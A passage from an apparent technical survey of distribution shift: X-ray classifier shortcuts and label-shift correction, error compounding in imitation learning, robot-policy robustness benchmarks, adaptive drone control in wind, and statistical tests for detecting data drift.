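| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
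| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal at the two training hospitals, the internal test predicted the Indiana result well, and it overstated that result more as the rates grew more unequal. This is good evidence that the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, since the team changed little else. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the networks worse in Indiana, because the 95% intervals there extend about 0.09 either side of each figure. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815. Pooling data may well have helped, but the network's internal AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated its performance in Indiana.

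A classifier trained and tested at a single hospital can have the same problem. For portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

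Some shortcuts come from treatment and may exist at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis. A test at another hospital might not expose this weakness, because doctors there use drains too.

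### How newer networks transfer

Recent studies disagree about how much accuracy a network loses between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. The networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, had average AUCs across six labels of 0.76 to 0.89 on new Boston images. The same networks did little better than guessing on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, with average AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58.

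In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) also trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and obtained AUCs of about 0.80 on CheXpert. Using 512 × 512-pixel images and seven labels, they report losses of only 0.9 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale across five configurations and two outside collections.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the datasets, rather than the network design, are the main cause of poor transfer. They varied the design but used one training procedure throughout. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had more than five times as many training images from Boston, included more kinds of frontal view, and prepared the images differently. Neither study isolates the effect of these choices, but together they suggest that the loss in performance depends on more than the choice of hospitals.

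Small losses also occur with other kinds of scan. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025, reports that the AUC of a commercial program for finding prostate cancer on MRI fell from 0.95 to 0.91 at outside sites. Six studies are too few to show what is typical.

A good AUC at a new hospital also doesn't guarantee that a program's old threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, will still work there. Rafferty and Rajan set thresholds on the training hospital's data and left them unchanged elsewhere. One network, ResNet101, was trained on NIH images and ranked Spanish images almost as well as NIH ones, with an AUC of 0.895 against 0.913. But its specificity, the share of images without a finding that it correctly left unflagged, dropped from 84% on the NIH images to 9% on the Spanish ones.

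### When only the prevalence changes

Even if a classifier and its threshold work exactly as before, a change in prevalence alters what an alarm means. Take a classifier with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the patients who have the disease, and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, 100 have the disease and 95 of them trigger an alarm. So do 99 of the 9,900 healthy patients. The share of alarms that are true is

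95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 49%

At 0.1% prevalence, only 10 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. The classifier raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and 99.9 false ones, so the share falls to

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

A doctor used to finding disease in half of the flagged patients will now find it in only one in eleven or twelve. The overall error rate does not reveal this change. It even falls slightly, from 1.04% to 1.00%, because the classifier is wrong less often on healthy patients than on sick ones.

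The results of Zech and colleagues show this effect. They reset the threshold at each hospital so that the network would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The NIH network then had similar specificity at NIH (24.7%) and Mount Sinai (21.2%), but only 1.5% of its alarms at NIH were true, compared with 40.1% at Mount Sinai.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A hospital may know that its patients have changed without knowing the new prevalence of a disease. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data with 0.1% prevalence. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Their method, black-box shift estimation, estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's predictions, without access to its internal workings or labels from January.

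Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, both measured on labelled data from before the change. Let π be the unknown new prevalence and m the share of new patients whom the classifier flags. Flagged patients either have the disease or do not, so

m = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Under label shift, the classifier flags the same share of each group as before, so the old values of s and f still apply. Solving for π gives

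π = (m − f) / (s − f)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, a false-positive rate of 0.1 and 17% of new patients flagged, the estimate is

π = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

The raw share of 17% was too high because false alarms made up more than half of it. In the January example, the raw share would be too low. A classifier with 80% sensitivity that flagged 0.1% of patients at 0.1% prevalence must have had a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. At those rates, flagging 5% of patients would imply a prevalence of about 6.2%.

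With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces s and f. It records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and the method solves one linear equation per class. Every class in the new data must have appeared in the training data, and the classifier's answers must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. With two classes, this second condition means that s and f must differ, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

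A weak classifier also makes the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 new patients, the 17% has a standard error of 1.2 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives the prevalence a standard error of 1.7 points. If the classifier flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 13 points. Errors in s and f add further error to the estimate, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that inverting the matrix can amplify even small errors.

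Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow, provided that the assumptions hold. Epidemiologists had used a forerunner of the estimator in 1966. Lipton and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs and changed the class frequencies themselves, so the label-shift assumption was true by design. A hospital can't assume that it holds.

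### Correcting a single probability

Once the hospital has an estimate of the new prevalence, it can correct the probability for each patient. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given an X-ray x are

[P(pneumonia) / P(no pneumonia)] × [P(x | pneumonia) / P(x | no pneumonia)]

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the image. The second measures how much better the image fits pneumonia than its absence, and label shift leaves it unchanged. The correction therefore replaces only the first factor:

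new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia was 1% in training and is now 10%. The prevalence odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11. If the classifier gives an X-ray a 20% probability of pneumonia, the old odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new odds are 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, and the corrected probability is 2.75/3.75, or about 73%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the patients, but a doctor who wants to act on any probability above 50% must now act on original scores above 8.3%.

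The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals could make a similar adjustment on its own by giving higher scores to images with Mount Sinai's marks. This is sound as long as the marks indicate the current prevalence of pneumonia. If pneumonia became rare at Mount Sinai, the network would still raise the scores of images with those marks.

Unlike black-box shift estimation, this correction needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate at the old prevalence. Of the patients given a 20% score there, about 20% must have had pneumonia. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed rates, where a well-calibrated classifier has a slope of 1. Between hospitals, the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. The correction addresses the part of that error that comes from the difference in prevalence, but it cannot repair scores that are wrong for other reasons.

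### When the scanner changes as well

Suppose that the true prevalence is again 10%, but the hospital has installed a new scanner. On its images, the classifier's sensitivity is 0.6 and its false-positive rate is 0.2. It flags

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 24%

of patients. The hospital doesn't know about the new error rates and uses the old ones:

π = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%

The method's estimate is twice the true prevalence, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong. More unlabelled X-rays would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The error also affects individual patients' scores. For the X-ray with an original score of 20%, the correction now gives 86% instead of 73%, and even the original score may be unreliable on the new scanner.

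The rise from 17% to 24% has at least two possible explanations. Pneumonia may have doubled while the classifier works as before, or pneumonia may be unchanged while the classifier has become worse. A statistical test could flag the rise, but the hospital can't tell from the 24% alone which explanation is true. The method has one equation with three unknowns, π, s and f, and can solve it only by assuming that s and f have stayed the same.

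Lipton and colleagues suggest checking that assumption by reweighting the hospital's old labelled images to match the estimated class frequencies, then comparing their features with those of the new images. If only the frequencies have changed, the features should match within sampling error. A new scanner would probably make them differ. But if a network can identify the hospital from almost any part of an image, a sensitive enough check will find differences between any two hospitals, including differences that do not affect the diagnosis. Label shift is more plausible within one hospital over a winter, with the same machines and similar patients, than between Mount Sinai and NIH.

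A small labelled sample is more informative. If radiologists label 200 randomly chosen X-rays from the new scanner and find pneumonia in 20, the estimated prevalence is 10% with a standard error of about 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with 20%. With only 20 pneumonia cases, the sample gives just a rough estimate of the new sensitivity, so the hospital would need more positive cases to set a new threshold. The radiologists must also apply the definition of pneumonia used in the original test. Automatic labels are a poor substitute. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report with no findings that suggest pneumonia, which the labelling software had recorded as a positive case.

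The right correction depends on the kind of shift. If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can keep the classifier and adjust its probabilities. If the scanner has changed the images, the hospital has to measure the error rates again and may have to retrain the classifier. If the hospitals define pneumonia differently, it must first decide which definition the classifier should follow.

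## Learned control policies that create their own shift

A program that steers a car helps determine what its camera records next, whereas a chest X-ray classifier can misread one patient without affecting the next patient's image. If the steering program turns the wheel slightly too far, the next frame comes from a slightly different position on the road. After several such errors, the car may be at an angle that never appeared in the training data. The program's own actions can cause this shift even if the road, the weather and the camera stay the same.

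A policy is a rule that maps the state of a machine and its surroundings to an action. Developers often train one by imitation learning, in which they record an expert doing the task and train the policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary labelled examples. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car halfway out of the lane. The trained policy's own errors can take the car into these rarely recorded states. This is a covariate shift, because the distribution of states changes while the correct action for each state stays the same.

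### How errors compound

A test on held-out recordings of an expert measures how often a policy errs in states the expert reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this test can greatly underestimate the policy's loss in deployment, which can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, measured in the expert's states, and let ε be the average over all steps, so that the ε_t add up to Tε. Now imagine that the policy and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events. They stay in identical states until their actions first differ, so the probability that they part at step t is at most ε_t. From then on, the policy can lose at most 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Therefore

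extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

Take a policy that errs with probability 0.0001 a step over 1,000 steps and can never get back on course. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it then loses T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives the average number of steps off course:

T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε ≈ 1,000 − 951.6 ≈ 48

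The policy makes no errors in about 90% of runs, and in the rest it spends an average of about 509 steps off course. If the task were twice as long, the average across all runs would nearly quadruple, to 187 steps.

A policy that recovers immediately loses only one step per error, or 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 steps on average. This loss is almost 500 times smaller than that of a policy that never recovers, yet both policies would score 99.99% on the expert's recordings.

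The bound T²ε gives 100 steps here, about twice the actual figure, because it allows for the worst possible timing of errors. If all the errors came at the first step, 10% of runs would lose all 1,000 steps.

### DAgger

Developers can avoid the quadratic bound by training a policy on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a linear bound for a policy with a low error rate in those states in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε now be this error rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

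The proof imagines runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later replaces a single action of the expert with one of the policy's, in a state that the policy has reached. This adds nothing if the two actions agree and at most u if they differ. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes, so

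extra cost ≤ uTε

If the expert can always repair an error while losing only one step, u is 1 and the policy in the example loses at most 0.1 steps. If a single error sends the car over a cliff, which even an expert can't repair, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to obtain such a policy:

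1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, which keeps a poor early policy from spending most of its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

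After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate, over all the rounds, of the best single policy the learner could have chosen. If no available policy can imitate the expert in all the states encountered in those rounds, ε_N stays high and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

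Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 × 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

Training the behaviour-cloning policy on more of the human player's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies from different rounds at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

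The gap in the recordings is clearer in a second game, Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because no recording showed how to get free. With DAgger, the policy got stuck in early rounds, received the correct action for that situation and learned to escape.

DAgger helped much less when earlier outputs made up only a small part of the next input. In a test on handwritten words, the program identified each letter from an image of that letter and the program's guess at the previous one. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

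Step 2 is harder to justify on a public road than in a kart-racing game, where falling off the track does no damage. On the road, a human driver or a fallback controller would have to be ready to take over. The expert also has to label situations that the expert did not create. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that such access to an expert can be costly or infeasible, and that learning only from recordings remains the dominant practice.

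### Whether longer tasks must be harder to imitate

Foster and colleagues also dispute that the performance loss from behaviour cloning must grow quadratically with the task length T. The bound T²ε assumes a given error rate per step, ε. They instead ask how much performance a policy will lose after training on n demonstrations, and point out that longer demonstrations can contain more information about the expert.

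A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the developer rejects every candidate that disagrees with any demonstration at any step. A candidate that would depart from the expert in a share p of runs survives with probability (1 − p)^1,000, which is at most e^(−1,000p). To keep the chance that any such candidate survives below 1%, it is enough that

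1,000 × e^(−1,000p) = 0.01, which gives p ≈ 1.15%

So the chosen policy will almost certainly depart from the expert in at most about 1.15% of runs, however long the task is. The average loss is then at most 11.5 steps in a 1,000-step task and 23 in a 2,000-step task. The older analysis uses the same logarithm to bound the error rate per step, then multiplies by T². Ignoring constant factors, this gives a bound of 11,500 steps for a 1,000-step task, which guarantees nothing.

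Both analyses are correct, but one holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while the other holds the share of failed runs fixed. For that share to stay the same, the error rate per step must fall. In the earlier example, a 2,000-step task would then have an error rate of 0.00005 per step, and the average loss would rise from 48 steps to 97 rather than 187.

Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability a policy gave to the expert's action. They assume that the candidate policies include the expert's. For the linear bound, they also assume that the expert is deterministic and that the same policy applies at every step, so that an example from one step helps at others. With a separate policy for each step, the bound becomes quadratic again. Under their assumptions, they show that DAgger and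 similar methods cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further conditions on the set of policies.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the reward gap between the expert and a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions did not grow as the task got longer. In an Atari game with discrete actions, the gap shrank slightly. The kart experiment probably violated their assumptions, because a linear formula on a very small image can hardly reproduce everything a human player does. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice and that DAgger sometimes helps, but they consider current theory too coarse to explain when either happens.

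Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this theory does not carry over to most robots. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, because the angle is a real number. Its performance then depends on whether the small deviation shrinks or grows.

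For example, let x_t be a drone's distance from its path and u_t its correction:

x_(t+1) = 0.9 × x_t + u_t

With no correction, a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step. If a learned policy applies u_t = 0.2 × x_t, the deviation grows by 10% instead. A deviation of 1 millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100. If the expert's drone never left the path, every recording has x_t = 0 and u_t = 0, so this policy fits the data as well as one that does nothing.

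Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of systems that are both stable when left alone, but where the expert's way of controlling one makes the other unstable. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to imitate the expert, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilizes one of them. As a result, the policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone.

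In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Random control inputs were worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because the errors from random inputs did not build up. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary cloning. Their errors fell further when they executed actions in chunks of four or eight without using new state measurements in between.

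Behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies chunking and deliberately varied demonstrations as remedies. But if the system is unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

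These are worst-case results, and the walker experiment shows that continuous actions don't always lead to growing errors. For a particular robot, the outcome depends on how it responds to small deviations and whether the demonstrations include any. A low error on held-out demonstrations does not indicate either one.

### Robot arms in changed scenes

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Several models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. But as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test repeats the training tasks and changes the objects' starting positions so little that a viewer can hardly see the difference.

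Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven things one at a time and measured how often ten models still completed the task. The success rates of five of them, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's start | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
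| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Starting the arm in a new position comes closest to the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, because the policy begins away from the demonstrated path. None of the ten models succeeded in much more than half of these attempts.

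Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. For example, they moved the camera overlooking the scene up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees. They moved only this camera, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a second camera on the robot's wrist. When they blacked out the overview camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

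The fairly good scores with reworded instructions can be explained by models ignoring the instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still went for the original object. The model had learned what to do in each familiar scene and could complete the task without using the instruction.

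Zhou and colleagues saw the same behavior in other tests. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

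Moving the target object reduced success the most. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes when the object was up to about 0.4 units away. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two models in none.

These results are much worse than π0's 70.4% success rate on changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus, but that category also includes scenes in which Fei and colleagues only added unfamiliar objects, which several models handled well. Success also dropped sharply in LIBERO-Plus when they moved the target.

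Fei and colleagues continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more varied data, using more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position.

Newer models have overcome the weakness to changed starting positions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a 96.2% success rate on LIBERO-Plus when starting positions change, 6.5 points above its best competitor. Its overall score was 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5. It still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene.

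Robustness to one change doesn't reliably carry over to another, even with the same training method. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied a new method to two pre-trained networks and compared each with its own baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With a changed camera, the new version of one network completed 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and failed 9 that its baseline completed. For the other network, the numbers were 31 and 28. That network improved most clearly on tasks with changed robot states, where the first network gained nothing.

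Another benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares each policy's performance under a shift with its performance in unchanged scenes. This separates sensitivity to the shift from general ability. When instructions were reworded, for instance, OpenVLA kept 35% of its original success rate and π0 kept 65%.

These scores all come from simulation, so they show which changes a policy is sensitive to but not how often it would fail in a real kitchen or factory.

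### When the same action has a different effect

None of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters an object's weight or a surface's friction. Changing either would affect the system's dynamics, P(s′|s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A change in the dynamics is the counterpart of concept shift if the state and action are treated as the input and the next state as the correct answer.

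Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, full braking stops the car in about 12 metres. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2, it takes about 49 metres. A policy that learned on dry roads to brake at 20 metres will hit the pedestrian on snow, even though the speed, distance and brake command are the same.

A controller can measure the result of its action a fraction of a second later and compare it with the predicted result, whereas a hospital needs radiologists to label new X-rays. Monitors for programs that predict other road users' trajectories can use similar feedback. But the controller gets feedback only on actions it has taken, so if a car has not braked, accelerated hard or turned since it reached the snow, its controller has little data about the friction.

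Randomly varying physical properties such as mass and friction during training can help prepare a policy for such changes. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, argue that this produces a policy that works well on average over many conditions but is not precise in any particular one. They designed a drone controller that adapts to the wind during flight.

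The method assumes that the forces of the air on the drone follow a common pattern in all winds. It writes the force f as

f ≈ φ(x) × a

Here x describes the drone's motion, attitude and motor commands. The team trained the neural network φ before the flight and then left it unchanged. The coefficients a determine how to combine φ's outputs in the current wind. Alongside φ, the team trained a second network to identify the wind condition from φ's outputs, and trained φ to prevent this. As a result, a carried the information about the wind. The training data were only 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 22 km/h.

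In flight, the controller estimates the force 50 times a second, compares it with the prediction and adjusts a. In a simplified version with a single coefficient, the update is

new a = old a + γ × φ × (measured force − φ × old a)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Let φ be 0.5, a be 4 and γ be 2. The predicted force is 2 newtons. If the measured force is 3, the new a is 4 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 5, which predicts 2.5 newtons and halves the error. If the wind stays steady, five such updates reduce the error to about 3% of its original size within a tenth of a second. Neural-Fly's actual rule also uses the drone's distance from its intended path. The controller then compensates for the predicted force.

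O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel and compared Neural-Fly with other controllers. The mean distance from the intended path, in centimetres, was:

| Controller | No wind | 15 km/h | 31 km/h | 44 km/h | Varying, 22 to 39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI (adaptive) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
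| Neural-Fly update without the trained network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Much of the improvement over the conventional controller came from rapid adaptation, which INDI also provides without a learned model. The trained network reduced the error further, most clearly in varying wind. It also worked when trained on data from a drone that weighed about half as much.

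Neural-Fly remained the most accurate controller at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, but its average error rose to 8.7 centimetres, three times as large as in still air. In another test, the drone flew through gates with about 10 centimetres of clearance in a wind of only 11 km/h. The error measured in the stronger wind would leave almost none of that clearance.

The adaptation works only if some choice of a can describe the new force. Winds of different speeds evidently meet this condition well enough, but a broken propeller or a parcel swinging on a rope may produce forces that no combination of the learned building blocks can match. The controller also needs accurate measurements. Outdoors, with satellite positioning instead of the laboratory's motion-tracking cameras, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres in wind of up to 17 km/h, about twice the error at a similar speed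 in the tunnel. The motors also need enough spare thrust to make the correction.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, tracking errors shrink exponentially to within a limit that depends on how well the network models the aerodynamic forces. They adapt only the coefficients because updating a whole network in flight would be slow and could make the drone unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues later showed that imitation learning can fail on unstable systems, but their result doesn't apply to Neural-Fly, which does not learn to fly from demonstrations. Engineers designed the feedback that keeps the drone in the air, and the network only estimates the force that their equations leave out.

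## Statistical tests that detect a change in the data

Neural-Fly soon receives feedback on errors in its estimate of the force on the drone, but most learned components do not. A camera system receives each new frame without the correct label, so developers often compare a group of recent inputs with a group of older ones. This comparison can also reveal a change in proportions, such as a rise in the share of night frames.

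### Comparing two groups of images

A two-sample test measures the difference between two groups of data and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. Developers usually conclude that the data have changed if the p-value is below 5%. With this threshold, the test raises a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

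The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per image, such as a classifier's confidence. Let F_old(z) be the share of old images whose value is z or lower, and F_new(z) the same share for new images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose a developer has 100 old and 100 new images. The model's confidence is 0.7 or lower on 20 of the old images and 45 of the new ones. This is the largest gap at any confidence value, so Z is 0.25. With samples of this size, chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the developer would conclude that the images have changed.

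A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities per image, and the developer can test each of them. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less even if the tests are not independent. For ten tests the limit becomes 0.5%, so the gap must exceed about 0.245. With 10,000 images in each group, a gap of about 0.0245 would be enough.

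Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. A function called a kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows. The squared MMD is

average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the developer shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

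### Which combination detects most shifts

Both tests lose power on raw images, which consist of thousands of pixel values. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore compared several ways of reducing an image to 32 numbers or fewer before testing. They used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. They created ten shifts by adding noise, rotating and moving images, removing images of one class, or combining such changes. They also included adversarial changes, which an algorithm designs to mislead a classifier. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each combination of reduction method and test detected at the 5% limit, for different numbers of new images.

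| What the test compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Classifier's final answers | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |

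The untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that compresses each image. A domain classifier is a network trained to distinguish old images from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on images it was not trained on, the two groups differ. The researchers did not run MMD on 10,000 images because the computation it requires grows quickly with sample size.

KS tests on the classifier's probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. These tests are convenient because a deployed classifier already produces those probabilities. The idea comes from black-box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, but they also detected shifts that violated this assumption.

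The strength of the shift mattered as much as the number of images. With 100 new images, the best combination detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 10,000, it detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. It also did worse when few images had changed. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten. With the same number of images, it detected only 40% of shifts that removed images of one class, which are especially hard to detect because each remaining image looks normal.

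These percentages depend on the mixture of shifts the researchers chose, so they do not give the chance of detecting snow on a road. Reducing images to probabilities can also hide a change, since very different images may produce the same probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues think this is unlikely unless someone designs the images to do this.

The same tests are still in use. DataEval's *Drift*, a guide to a software library for monitoring data, lists KS, MMD and domain-classifier tests, along with others that are more sensitive to changes in extreme values.

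### Checking a stream again and again

A two-sample test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for a single comparison. A hospital that runs one every week on fresh data has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated repeating a test as data accumulated. The test should have had a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the share of runs with a false alarm quickly rose above that. Dividing the 10% among all the checks fixed this but made the test much less sensitive.

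Sequential tests are designed for continuous checking. E. S. Page published one of the best known, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each observation:

new S = max(0, old S + ln(probability after the change / probability before it))

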